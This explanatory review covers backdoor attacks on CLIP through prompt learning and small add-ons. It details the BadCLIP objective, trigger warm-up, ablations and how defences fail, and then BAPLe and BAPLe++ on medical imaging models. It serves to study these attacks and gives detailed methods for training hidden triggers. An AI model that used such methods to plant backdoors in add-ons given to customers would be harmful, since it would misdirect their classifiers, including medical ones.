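# Backdoors planted through prompt learning and lightweight adaptation of CLIP models

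## How CLIP is adapted with a few trained parameters, and what a backdoor is

CLIP is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in 2021. Given a photograph and a list of category names, it picks the name that fits best, even if it was never given labelled examples of those categories. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images and captions from the internet. They also published the weights, the numbers that determine what the networks compute.

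Retraining a model of that size is impractical for most users and can damage what the model has already learned. A common alternative is to keep CLIP's weights fixed and train a small *add-on*, which can be a few learned vectors in the text input, some learned pixels on the image, or a small extra network. Some users train the add-on themselves, while others send their data to a company that trains it and returns a file of numbers that people can't readily interpret.

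A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model. The model works normally until a particular pattern, the *trigger*, appears in the input, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. Early backdoor attacks on CLIP altered CLIP's own weights. *BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) and *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can get the same effect by training only the add-on. A user who compares the CLIP weights with the official release will then find no difference.

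### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of 512 numbers in the ViT-B/16 version. The text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Radford and colleagues trained both encoders on batches of 32,768 images with their captions, so that each image's vector pointed in nearly the same direction as its own caption's vector and away from those of the other captions in the batch.

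To classify pictures, the user writes one phrase per class ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat") and the text encoder produces one vector for each. CLIP takes the cosine similarity between the image vector and every class vector; this is the cosine of the angle between them, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. It divides each similarity by a number called the temperature and passes the results through a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities:

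$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x),\,g(t_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(\cos(f(x),\,g(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

Here *x* is the image, *f* the image encoder, *g* the text encoder, *t<sub>i</sub>* the phrase for class *i*, *K* the number of classes and τ the temperature. CLIP predicts the class with the highest probability.

CLIP learned the temperature during training, under a limit that keeps division by it from multiplying the similarities by more than 100. At that limit, a class that leads the runner-up by only 0.03 in cosine similarity is about 20 times as probable, since e³ is roughly 20. An attacker may therefore not have to move any vector very far to change the answer.

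The class vectors also serve the same purpose as the trained final layer of an ordinary image classifier. Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as generating a linear classifier from the class names. Changing the text input therefore changes the classifier, even though the encoder's weights stay the same.

### What the add-ons train

A hand-written prompt needs no training, but its wording affects accuracy. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, found that putting "a" before the class name raised accuracy on Caltech101, a set of everyday object photos, by more than 5 points. Their method, CoOp, learns the prompt so that the user doesn't have to choose the words. The text encoder first converts any text into vectors of 512 numbers, and CoOp fills the slots around the class name with learned *context vectors*, which need not match any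 real word. Training compares CLIP's predictions on a few labelled images with the right answers and passes the correction back through the text encoder to the context vectors, while both encoders stay frozen. The result is a *fixed prompt*, which is the same for every image.

CoOp was less accurate than plain CLIP on classes it had not been trained on. The same group reported this about six months later in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022). They split the classes of 11 datasets in half, trained on one half (the *seen* classes) and tested on both. On average, plain CLIP with hand-written prompts scored 69.3% on the seen classes and 74.2% on the *unseen* ones, while CoOp scored 82.7% and 63.2%.

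Their remedy was CoCoOp, which adds a *context generator* (they call it a Meta-Net). This small network takes the image vector from the frozen image encoder and outputs one vector of 512 numbers, which CoCoOp adds to each of the context vectors:

$$v_m(x)=v_m+h_\theta(x)$$

Training changes only the context vectors *v<sub>m</sub>* and the generator's parameters θ. Accuracy on unseen classes rose to 71.7%, while accuracy on seen classes fell by about two points. Extra capacity doesn't explain the gain, because CoOp's accuracy on unseen ImageNet classes fell when Zhou and colleagues gave it 60 context vectors to bring it close to CoCoOp in size. Security papers sometimes describe the method more compactly. For example, *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole context as the generator's output and describes the generator as the only trained part.

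Under CoOp, the class vectors are the same for all images, so a user can compute them once and store them. Under CoCoOp, they depend on the image, so the text encoder has to run again for each image, which is slow. *MaPLe* (2022), which introduced a rival prompting method, reported that CoCoOp processed 15 images per second in batches of 100, compared with 1,353 for CoOp. CoCoOp also lets anything in the image, including a trigger, affect the text side of the comparison, and BadCLIP depends on this.

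Other add-ons work on the image side, where the terminology is inconsistent. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models*, note that researchers use "visual prompting" and "visual prompt tuning" interchangeably. They propose reserving the first term for learned pixels and the second for learned tokens inside the network.

In *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) learned a prompt made of pixels, a single coloured border that they added to every image before passing it to CLIP. Both encoders and the text prompt ("This is a photo of a…") stayed fixed, and training changed only the border's pixel values. Average accuracy over 12 datasets rose from 54.2% to 78.2%. Most of the gain came from tasks that CLIP handles badly on its own, such as reading house numbers, where accuracy rose from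 5.1% to 88.4%. The border slightly reduced accuracy on pet breeds and food.

Visual prompting derives partly from an attack called adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker learns an image perturbation that makes someone else's model perform a new task. Bahng and colleagues point out that a visual prompt uses the same technique for a benign purpose. They don't limit how visible the border may be, whereas an attacker trying to hide would have to.

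Token prompts need access to the model's internals. A vision transformer such as ViT-B/16 cuts the image into patches and represents each as a vector, or token. *Visual Prompt Tuning* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2022) inserted learned tokens beside the image's own, either only before the first layer ("shallow") or with new ones at every layer ("deep"). It trained these tokens and a linear output layer while keeping the transformer frozen. The main experiments used an image-only transformer; in CLIP, the text encoder's class vectors can replace the output layer. Once trained, a pixel border can be used without access to the model's internals, so its owner can add it to pictures and send them to a model on a remote server.

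An *adapter* is a small trained module that transforms a frozen encoder's features, as in *CLIP-Adapter* (2021), or sits between the encoder's layers. It does not change the prompts.

### How small the add-ons are

By default, CoCoOp trains four context vectors, which start as the word vectors for "a photo of a". Each contains 512 numbers, giving 2,048 trained parameters. The generator reduces its 512 inputs to 32 numbers and expands them back to 512, so it has 2 × 512 × 32 = 32,768 weights. Together, these make 34,816 parameters, the figure in Zhou and colleagues' paper. *MaPLe* lists 35,360. The difference of 544 is the number of bias terms (32 + 512), which the lower count evidently leaves out.

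Bahng and colleagues calculate that a border *p* pixels wide, on an image of height *H* and width *W* with *C* colour channels, has 2*Cp*(*H* + *W* − 2*p*) trained parameters. Their border was 30 pixels wide on a 224 by 224 colour image, so it had 2 × 3 × 30 × (224 + 224 − 60) = 69,840 parameters.

CLIP ViT-B/16 has 149.62 million parameters, according to *Consistency-guided Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2023). The adapter count in the table below comes from *Towards Efficient Vision-Language Tuning* (2023).

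| Add-on | What training changes | Trained numbers | Relative to CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| CoOp, four vectors | Context vectors | 2,048 | 0.0014% |
| CoCoOp | Context vectors and generator | 35,360 | 0.024% |
| Pixel border, 30 wide | Pixel values | 69,840 | 0.047% |
| 50 token prompts, shallow | Tokens at the first layer* | 38,400 | 0.026% |
| 50 token prompts, deep | Tokens at all 12 layers* | 460,800 | 0.31% |
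| Adapter | A module on or inside the encoder | 525,500 | 0.35% |

*Without the output layer.

At four bytes per number, the CoOp prompt takes up 8 kilobytes, compared with about 600 megabytes for the model. Some variants of the prompt are larger: CoOp originally used 16 vectors by default, and its version with 16 separate vectors for each class would need 8.2 million numbers for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

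### What counts as a backdoor, and how to measure one

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard early example of a backdoor in *BadNets*. They trained a street-sign classifier that performed well on ordinary pictures but classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a certain sticker on it. They were considering outsourced training, where the customer tests the delivered network on their own pictures, none of which has the sticker, and sees good results.

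A backdoor has two parts, a trigger and a *target class*, the class the attacker wants the model to assign to every input with the trigger. The trigger may be a visible patch or a faint change to every pixel. The attacker interferes with training so that the model learns to respond to the trigger, which the attacker can then reuse on other images. To make an adversarial example, an attacker leaves training alone and searches for a change to an input that causes the trained model to make a mistake.

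Researchers report two measures. *Clean accuracy* is the share of images without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the target class. The attacker wants an attack success rate close to 100% and clean accuracy no lower than that of a model without a backdoor.

Neither number means much without a baseline, because even a clean model puts some triggered images in the target class, sometimes a large fraction of them. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) measured this fraction for CLIP. It was 2% on traffic signs but 54% on house numbers with "zero" as the target, so the attack's 100% success rate on house numbers is much less of an achievement than its 99.8% on traffic signs.

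For a fair comparison, the clean accuracy of a backdoored add-on should also be measured against that of a backdoor-free add-on trained on the same data. Plain CLIP is too weak a baseline because CoOp gains 13 points over it on seen classes. A backdoored prompt could lose several of those points and still look like an improvement to the customer.

### Earlier attacks changed the encoder

Before anyone attacked the add-ons, researchers had put backdoors into CLIP in two ways. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, poisoned the training data. They placed a small checkerboard patch on some images, gave these images captions about the target class, and trained CLIP models from scratch on the mixture. With 300 such images among 3 million, the attack success rate reached about 50%, and accuracy on ordinary images showed no statistically significant fall.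 The captions had to vary because, if they were all alike, training could match them to the patched images by moving one text vector. With many different captions, it is simpler to move the vectors of the patched images, which puts the backdoor in the image encoder. Any two images with the patch ended up with a similarity of 0.78 in that encoder, compared with about 0.1 for unrelated natural images.

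BadEncoder starts from a trained, clean model and fine-tunes its image encoder with an objective that has three terms. The first pulls the vectors of triggered images towards the vector of a reference picture from the target class. The second keeps the reference picture's vector where the clean encoder put it, so that the classifier still recognises the picture. The third does the same for ordinary images, to protect clean accuracy. Jia, Liu and Gong applied this to OpenAI's CLIP using the training images of CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, and tested it with hand-written prompts on STL10, another ten-class set. The attack success rate was 99.96%, against a baseline of 10.08%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.8%.

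Bai and colleagues observe that the first route requires access to the pretraining data and the second requires a large stock of extra images, while prompt learning works with 16 images per class. Both routes also change the image encoder's weights, so the backdoored model no longer matches a clean original. An attacker who supplies only the add-on can leave those weights unchanged.

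## BadCLIP: a trigger that changes both the image features and the text features

BadCLIP exploits CoCoOp's context generator, the small network that produces a new prompt for each image. Bai and colleagues presented BadCLIP at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024 as the first backdoor attack on CLIP in the prompt learning stage. Their trigger is a faint noise pattern added to the image. Like any image trigger, it shifts the image vector. The context generator takes that vector as input, so the trigger also changes the prompt and therefore the text vector of every class.

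Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) presented an unrelated attack at the same conference, also called *BadCLIP*, that changes CLIP's encoders. They fine-tuned CLIP on 500,000 pairs of images and captions, including 1,500 images to which they had added a small patch and a caption about the target class, "banana". *BadCLIP++* (2026) continues the work on encoders, while *SABRE-FL* (2025) builds on the prompt attack by Bai and colleagues. "BadCLIP" in a later paper can therefore refer to either attack.

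### What the attacker controls

The attacker is a company that trains prompts for customers. Bai and colleagues assume that the company knows CLIP's architecture and weights and has 16 labelled images per class. They list the need to know the architecture and weights as a limitation, but this information is freely available when the customer uses a CLIP model with public weights.

A customer may apply the add-on to images unlike those the attacker trained it on. The paper therefore tests the attack on the same classes the attacker used for training, on different classes from the same dataset, on a different dataset, and on images in a different style.

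The add-on must also beat CLIP with a hand-written prompt on ordinary images, or customers would have no reason to use it.

The finished classifier accepts only images from its users, so the attacker can change the text input only through the image. In the experiments, the researchers add the trigger to the image's pixel values. A real attacker would need a way to alter the image file before the model classifies it, for example by being the person who uploads it.

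### The training objective

Bai and colleagues write the generator's output as *h<sub>θ</sub>*(*x*), the full set of context vectors for image *x*, where θ stands for the trained parameters. They write the class probabilities that CLIP computes with these context vectors as *p̃*. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \tilde p(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \tilde p(t\mid x+\delta)\big],\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

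Here *y* is the correct class, *t* is the target class, δ is the trigger, and 𝔼 is the average over the training images. Each loss is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of the desired answer, and it grows as the probability of that answer falls. The first loss is computed on clean images, and an honest provider would minimise it too. The second is computed on the same images with the trigger added, and its desired answer is the target class.

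The condition on the right keeps the trigger faint by limiting the change in each pixel's colour values to at most ε, which is 4 on a scale of 0 to 255 in the main experiments. The resulting images scored 0.96 on a standard measure of structural similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. On three datasets, Bai and colleagues found almost no difference in attack success for limits between 1 and 4, so the trigger could be even fainter.

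Training adjusts both the generator and the trigger, while the encoders stay frozen. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the trigger has 150,528 values, about four times the number of trained parameters in a standard CoCoOp add-on. The attacker gives the customer only the add-on and keeps the trigger.

### Why the trigger is trained first

Bai and colleagues got worse results when they trained the generator and the trigger together from the start. They suspect that the joint problem is hard to solve from a random starting point because the two losses have different objectives. So they first run a warm-up stage, where they keep the generator at its random initial values and train only the trigger, using only the second loss. They then train both together on the full objective.

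The warm-up mainly protects clean accuracy. Without it, average accuracy fell from 79.55% to 78.10% on seen classes and from 69.86% to 67.80% on unseen ones. Attack success hardly changed, going from 99.52% to 99.64% on seen classes and from 99.02% to 98.43% on unseen ones. The warm-up may help clean accuracy because the trigger already pushes images towards the target, so the generator has to contribute less to the attack and can fit the clean images better.

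The model's parameters don't change during the warm-up, so this stage resembles searching for a universal adversarial perturbation, a single small pattern that makes an unmodified model misclassify many images.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show why changing the text as well as the image helps the attacker. The image shows a dog, the target class is "cat", and all other classes are ignored. At a temperature of 0.01, the odds of one class over the other are *e* raised to 100 times the difference between their text features' similarities to the image features.

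| Input | Similarity to "dog" | Similarity to "cat" | Odds | Triggered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.27 | 0.22 | 148 to 1 for "dog" | 5.01 |
| Trigger changes the image vector only | 0.26 | 0.24 | 7 to 1 for "dog" | 2.13 |
| Trigger changes the image and class vectors | 0.25 | 0.29 | 55 to 1 for "cat" | 0.02 |

On the clean image, "dog" leads by 0.05, so the odds in its favour are *e*⁵, or about 148 to 1. The trigger moves the image vector a little towards "cat", which cuts the lead to 0.02 and the odds to about 7 to 1, but the answer is still correct. If the class vectors move too, "cat" leads by 0.04 and the odds are about 55 to 1 in its favour. The last column gives −log *p̃*("cat"), which the second loss averages over the training images.

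In CoCoOp, all classes share the same context vectors, but changing them can still favour one class because the text encoder processes the context together with the class name. The same change can move the text features for "cat" a long way and those for "dog" very little. Training adjusts the context to raise the target class's similarity to the image relative to the other classes.

### Attack success and clean accuracy on 11 datasets

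The main experiment uses the same 11 datasets as CoCoOp, which include everyday objects, pet breeds, cars, food, textures, satellite images and human actions. Bai and colleagues trained on half of the classes in each dataset and tested on both halves, averaging the results over three runs. The target was always the first class in the training half, so measuring attack success on the unseen classes requires adding it to the list of possible answers, as Jindal and colleagues describe. The model can't return the target to a customer whose list of classes doesn't contain it.

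On average, the model assigned 99.52% of triggered images to the target class in tests on seen classes and 99.02% in tests on unseen classes. The lowest rate for any dataset was 96.93%, on the unseen classes of DTD, a texture dataset.

| Classes tested | CLIP, hand-written prompt | CoOp | CoCoOp | BadCLIP | BadCLIP attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, average of 11 datasets | 69.34% | 82.69% | 80.47% | 79.55% | 99.52% |
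| Unseen, average of 11 datasets | 74.22% | 63.22% | 71.69% | 69.86% | 99.02% |
| Unseen, OxfordPets (pet breeds) | 97.26% | 95.29% | 97.69% | 84.03% | 99.23% |
| Unseen, EuroSAT (satellite images) | 64.05% | 54.74% | 60.04% | 53.40% | 97.73% |
| Unseen, DTD (textures) | 59.90% | 41.18% | 56.00% | 49.77% | 96.93% |
| Unseen, FGVCAircraft (aircraft models) | 36.29% | 22.30% | 23.71% | 31.83% | 99.43% |

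*The columns before the last give clean accuracy.*

The backdoor lowers accuracy by 0.9 points on seen classes and 1.8 on unseen ones compared with CoCoOp, the same method without a backdoor. A customer who tests only the classes they paid for would probably not notice.

On some datasets, however, accuracy on unseen classes changes by much more than the average. It falls by 13.7 points on OxfordPets and by more than 6 on both EuroSAT and DTD. A gain of 8.1 points on FGVCAircraft partly offsets these losses, but CoCoOp does unusually badly on that dataset, scoring far below CLIP with a hand-written prompt. The average loss on the other ten datasets is 2.8 points. The drop on OxfordPets would be easy to spot without training a clean add-on for comparison, since a hand-written prompt scores 97.26% on the same images and the backdoored add-on scores 84.03%.

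The loss on OxfordPets may be partly due to the particular training runs. Jindal and colleagues trained BadCLIP again on ten of the 11 datasets and measured 92.74% accuracy on unseen pet breeds, against 96.66% for a clean CoCoOp model. They found no loss on EuroSAT, but accuracy on unseen DTD classes fell by 6.6 points, close to the original result. The attack remained effective, with average success rates of 99.04% on seen classes and 96.70% on unseen ones.

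Bai and colleagues do not report how often a clean CoCoOp model assigns the triggered images to the target class. Without that baseline, readers cannot tell how much of the attack's success comes from the backdoored add-on and how much from the optimised trigger.

### How little data the attack needs

The attacker needs fewer than sixteen images per class. With four, Bai and colleagues measured attack success above 98% on each of the three datasets they tried. With one, success was 98.01% on StanfordCars, 94.77% on UCF101 (human actions) and 88.25% on Caltech101. These figures are harmonic means of the success rates on seen and unseen classes, so a low rate on either would make them low.

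The choice of model made little difference to the attack's success rate. It stayed above 99% when ResNet-50, an older type of image network, replaced the vision transformer. On UCF101, it was 98.81% and 99.90% for two versions of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation trained on different data.

In another test, the model searched for captions that matched a photograph, instead of choosing from a list of classes. BadCLIP ranked a correct caption first for 85.2% of clean photographs, compared with 85.9% for CoCoOp. The attack succeeded on 98.3% of photographs with the trigger.

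### Transfer from ImageNet to other datasets

An attacker may not know what the customer will classify, so Bai and colleagues tested whether the attack works on datasets it wasn't trained on. They trained the generator and trigger on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, and used them unchanged on the other ten datasets. The attack success rate was 100% on nine of them and 99.77% on DTD, an average of 99.98%. Clean accuracy averaged 65.31%, compared with 65.74% for CoCoOp.

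These rates are even higher than those from training and testing on the same dataset, probably because ImageNet provides more varied training data. Taking 16 images from each of its 1,000 classes gives the attacker 16,000 pictures, whereas half the classes of OxfordPets give about 300. The ImageNet-trained version also scored 90.70% on clean pet photographs, compared with CoCoOp's 90.14%. A backdoor therefore need not greatly reduce accuracy on pets, although it did when the training data were pet photographs.

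The target in these tests was still a class from ImageNet, the training set. An attack on a food classifier, for example, would work only if that ImageNet class were among the possible answers alongside the foods. The transfer result shows that the trigger works on unfamiliar images and against unfamiliar competing classes, but not that the attacker can pick any of the customer's own classes as the target after training.

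The team also tested the ImageNet-trained attack on four altered versions of ImageNet, including one of sketches. The attack success rate was between 99.70% and 100%, and average clean accuracy was 59.35%, about half a percentage point below CoCoOp's.

### Comparison with BadEncoder

Bai and colleagues also compared BadCLIP with BadEncoder, the earlier attack on CLIP's image encoder. They used STL10, with "truck" as the target. Both attacks used 16 labelled images per class (160 in total), and BadEncoder also used the extra unlabelled images shown in the table.

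| Attack | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 50,000 from STL10 | 94.83% | 99.96% |
| BadEncoder | 5,000 from STL10 | 94.74% | 92.47% |
| BadEncoder | 1,000 from STL10 | 94.01% | 17.39% |
| BadEncoder | 5,000 from SVHN (house numbers) | 91.33% | 11.45% |
| BadCLIP | None | 95.13% | 98.57% |

BadEncoder is slightly more successful than BadCLIP when it has plenty of suitable images. It nearly fails with 1,000 of them, and with 5,000 pictures of house numbers it fails completely, doing no better than the roughly 10% success rate expected by chance.

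This supports the claim that BadCLIP needs much less data, but the two attacks also differ in other ways. BadCLIP optimises its trigger, while BadEncoder uses a plain white square. BadCLIP's attacker also trains the classifier that the customer will use. BadEncoder's attacker has a harder task, because they supply only an encoder and somebody else trains the classifier on it. Because of these differences, the table can't show how much of BadCLIP's advantage comes from attacking the prompt.

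### What happens with a fixed prompt

An ablation removes one component of a method to see what it contributes. In the paper's most informative ablation, Bai and colleagues replaced the context generator with context vectors that were the same for every image, and trained these vectors and a trigger with the same two losses. The trigger could still change the image vector, but not the class vectors.

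| Prompt | Seen: accuracy | Seen: attack success | Unseen: accuracy | Unseen: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed for all images | 76.19% | 95.31% | 62.73% | 2.21% |
| Produced from each image | 79.55% | 99.52% | 69.86% | 99.02% |

With the fixed prompt, the attack still succeeds 95.31% of the time on seen classes, so a backdoor doesn't need the text features to change with the trigger. On unseen classes the success rate falls to 2.21%, which is no better than choosing a class at random.

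The objective suggests why. With a fixed prompt, training shapes the trigger and the class vectors so that triggered images end up closer to the target than to the other seen classes. Training never compares the target with unseen classes, so a triggered image can easily be closer to one of those. With a context generator, the trigger can also change the context in a way that brings the target's vector closer to the image, and this evidently still works when the competing class names are new. Bai and colleagues credit the generator with the attack's ability to generalise, but they don't test this more detailed explanation.

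The fixed-prompt attack also lowers accuracy more than BadCLIP does. It scores 76.19% on seen classes, 6.5 points below CoOp, which uses a fixed prompt without a backdoor, while BadCLIP is only 0.9 points below CoCoOp. A fixed prompt has to work for both clean and triggered images, whereas a generator can produce a different prompt for each. Some of the 6.5-point gap may come from differences in training, though, because the researchers ran the fixed-prompt attack with BadCLIP's settings and CoOp with its own.

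The ablation suggests that a fixed prompt limits the damage to a customer, because this version of the attack works on the classes it was trained on but doesn't carry over to classes the customer adds later. The image-specific prompts that help CoCoOp on new classes also help BadCLIP's backdoor work on them.

### Giving the two encoders different inputs

Normally a triggered image affects both sides of the comparison at once. To separate the effects, Bai and colleagues computed the image vector from either the clean or the triggered image, and independently gave the context generator either the clean or the triggered version. They then measured the cosine similarity between the image vector and the target's class vector in all four combinations:

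- clean image vector, context from the clean image
- clean image vector, context from the triggered image
- triggered image vector, context from the clean image
- triggered image vector, context from the triggered image

Average similarity was highest in the last case, where the trigger changed both vectors. Bai and colleagues conclude that the attack succeeds because the two changes work together.

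The experiment only partly supports that conclusion, because it measures only similarity to the target class. The model's answer depends on whether the target scores higher than the other classes, and a new context changes their vectors too. In the worked example, a similarity of 0.29 for "cat" would not be enough if "dog" rose to 0.30. Attack success rates for the two mixed combinations would show directly whether either change is sufficient by itself, but the paper doesn't report them. The fixed-prompt ablation is stronger evidence that the text side matters, because it measures the model's answers.

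In a second analysis, Bai and colleagues plotted the vectors of images from ten ImageNet classes in two dimensions, with and without the trigger. The triggered images formed separate groups by class, so the image encoder still distinguished what they showed even though the classifier gave them all the same label. In ordinary image classifiers, a backdoor tends to gather all triggered images into one cluster, whatever they show, and much the same happened in the CLIP encoder that Carlini and Terzis poisoned.

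Jindal and colleagues found the clustering one step later, in the context generator's outputs. In their plots, the vectors of clean and triggered images largely overlap, but the generator's outputs for triggered images form a single tight cluster. They describe the generator as amplifying a tiny change in the image vector into a large change in the class vectors. The generator thus responds to the trigger's slight effect on the image vector with nearly the same context each time, whatever the picture shows. This would help explain why the attack transfers so well to new classes and datasets.

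Such plots compress 512 dimensions into two, which can distort distances, so they are weaker evidence than the success rates. But they are consistent with the ablation, and two separate groups produced them.

### Existing defences

Bai and colleagues tested several defences against the Caltech101 version of the attack. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left attack success at 98.9% on seen classes and 99.2% on unseen ones. CleanCLIP, a fine-tuning method designed to remove backdoors from CLIP, lowered these figures only to 89.2% and 86.6%. Removing neurons that react strongly to small changes in the input could eliminate the backdoor, but only with a large loss of accuracy on clean images.

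They also tested TeCo, which tries to recognise triggered images as they arrive by checking how the model's answers change when the images are corrupted. It scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Neural Cleanse, which looks for unusually small trigger patches, found nothing abnormal, as expected for a trigger that covers the whole image. Jindal and colleagues later designed a detector for faint, image-wide triggers, and it identified the target class in nine of their ten BadCLIP models.

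## BAPLe and BAPLe++: shared text prompts in medical image models

BadCLIP's fixed-prompt version worked on the classes used in training but failed on new ones. That weakness matters little to someone attacking a hospital that sorts X-rays into a set list of findings, because the hospital may never add a new class. *BAPLe* (Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) presents a fixed-prompt attack for this setting and tests it on four medical models that work like CLIP. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the poisoned prompt still works when a user loads it into a different model, and whether the user can repair it.

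The attacker in both papers is a company that adapts models for hospitals. A hospital sends a few labelled images and gets back a prompt for its task. The company could also publish the prompt for anyone to download.

Someone must later put the trigger on the images that the hospital classifies, and Khan and colleagues assume that the attacker can do this. One reviewer for MICCAI, the medical imaging conference that accepted the 2024 paper, called the clinical scenario poorly justified, and a senior reviewer recommended rejection because such attacks are not a common concern in the field. In their reply, Hanif and colleagues pointed to the risk that someone releases an infected version of an open model, but they did not explain who would alter a patient's scan.

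### How BAPLe trains the prompt and the trigger

The trigger has two parts. The first is a faint noise pattern that covers the whole image and is the same for every image. It changes each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, twice BadCLIP's limit. The second is a visible patch of 24 by 24 pixels in the bottom-left corner. Hanif and colleagues made the patch look like the logos and text labels that often appear on medical images, so that a radiologist might not find it suspicious.

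Training adjusts the context vectors *P* and the noise δ together, while both encoders stay frozen:

$$\min_{P,\delta}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\lambda_c\,\mathcal L\big(f(x;P),\,y\big)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\lambda_p\,\mathcal L\big(f(B(x);P),\,t\big)$$

$$B(x)=(x+\delta)\oplus q,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

*D<sub>c</sub>* is the set of clean training images, and *D<sub>p</sub>* is the much smaller set of poisoned ones. *B*(*x*) is the image with the noise added and the patch *q* pasted on, *t* is the target class, and the two λ values balance the two losses. The patch stays the same throughout.

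BAPLe's objective is close to BadCLIP's, but BAPLe's prompt is fixed, so once the hospital is using it, the trigger can change only the image vector, not the class vectors. Hanif and colleagues describe their method as adapting both the vision and text inputs, but it does so only during training.

The threat model describes an attacker who poisons part of the training data, but the attacker must also run the training, because the noise changes at every training step in response to the prompt. An outsider who only slipped a few altered images into a hospital's dataset could not carry out the attack.

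The main experiments used 32 labelled images per class, 16 context vectors and 50 passes through the data. Hanif and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 5%, but their example of 8 poisoned images out of 288 is nearer 3%. They also report that the attack changes only 0.1% of the model's parameters. The context vectors, at 512 numbers each, would make up only about 0.005% of a CLIP-sized model, so the reported figure probably includes the noise pattern, which has about 150,000 values on a standard colour image.

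### Results on X-rays and tissue images

Two of the models, MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP, were tested on chest X-rays. MedCLIP was trained on X-rays and radiology reports, and BioMedCLIP on 15 million medical images with captions. The other two, PLIP and QuiltNet, specialise in microscope images of tissue. PLIP was trained on 208,414 image-text pairs from medical Twitter and other public sources, according to the review *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology*.

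Hanif and colleagues used each class in turn as the target and averaged the results. They compared BAPLe with three older triggers: a BadNets patch, a slight warping of the image (WaNet), and a change to the image's frequency content designed for medical images (FIBA). They trained a prompt with each trigger in the same way, with the encoders frozen.

| Model | Dataset | Clean accuracy, clean prompt | Clean accuracy, BAPLe | Attack success, BadNets patch | Attack success, BAPLe |
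|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | COVID (X-ray) | 82.2% | 80.5% | 51.0% | 99.4% |
| MedCLIP | RSNA18 (X-ray) | 60.3% | 61.0% | 37.3% | 96.5% |
| MedCLIP | MIMIC (X-ray) | 58.5% | 47.2% | 28.4% | 99.1% |
| BioMedCLIP | COVID (X-ray) | 84.3% | 84.1% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| BioMedCLIP | RSNA18 (X-ray) | 58.2% | 62.0% | 94.2% | 99.8% |
| BioMedCLIP | MIMIC (X-ray) | 35.1% | 36.8% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| PLIP | Kather (tissue) | 90.8% | 91.6% | 60.1% | 98.7% |
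| PLIP | PanNuke (tissue) | 81.1% | 82.0% | 74.8% | 95.2% |
| PLIP | DigestPath (tissue) | 92.0% | 90.4% | 62.3% | 96.6% |
| QuiltNet | Kather (tissue) | 89.9% | 90.8% | 15.1% | 90.4% |
| QuiltNet | PanNuke (tissue) | 82.9% | 82.4% | 75.7% | 91.8% |
| QuiltNet | DigestPath (tissue) | 90.6% | 89.7% | 51.8% | 94.8% |

BAPLe's attack success averages 97% over the 12 settings, against 62% for the BadNets patch, 50% for FIBA and 43% for WaNet. Attacks that retrained the whole model on the same few images also did worse than BAPLe, and the best of them, again BadNets, averaged 73%. Hanif and colleagues suggest that this is because a large network overfits on so little data.

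In most settings the backdoor causes little or no loss of clean accuracy. Across 11 of the 12 settings, accuracy rises by 0.4 points on average. The exception is MedCLIP on MIMIC, where accuracy falls by 11.3 points to 47.2%, and Khan and colleagues got the same result when they ran the attack again. A hospital with no clean prompt for comparison might still accept 47.2%, since BioMedCLIP does worse on the same dataset even without a backdoor.

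Kather has nine classes, so a model that ignored the trigger would still put an average of 11% of the images in each target class, if the count includes images that already belong there. Against that baseline, the BadNets patch had almost no effect on QuiltNet on Kather. But the same kind of patch succeeded at least 94% of the time on BioMedCLIP, where an attacker would gain little from learned noise.

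### How much of the attack is the learned trigger

Most of the further tests used PLIP on Kather. Attack success was 82.8% with the patch alone, 93.7% with the noise alone, and 99.9% with both. These figures apparently come from the one target class on which the attack did best, so they overstate its overall success a little.

Clean accuracy stayed at about 91% with noise limits up to 16 but fell to 72.0% at a limit of 64. Enlarging the patch from 24 to 32 pixels a side lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 70.1%. The patch's position made little difference.

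BAPLe seems to need more data than BadCLIP. Its success rate was 61.3% with eight images per class and 0.8% with two. But with two images for each of nine classes, a 5% poisoning rate gives less than one poisoned image, so the attack may have had no poisoned images to train on in that run. BadCLIP's training adds the trigger to a copy of every image, which would explain much of the difference. BAPLe's success also depended heavily on the poisoning rate, rising from 58.6% at a rate of 1% to 95.2% at 3%.

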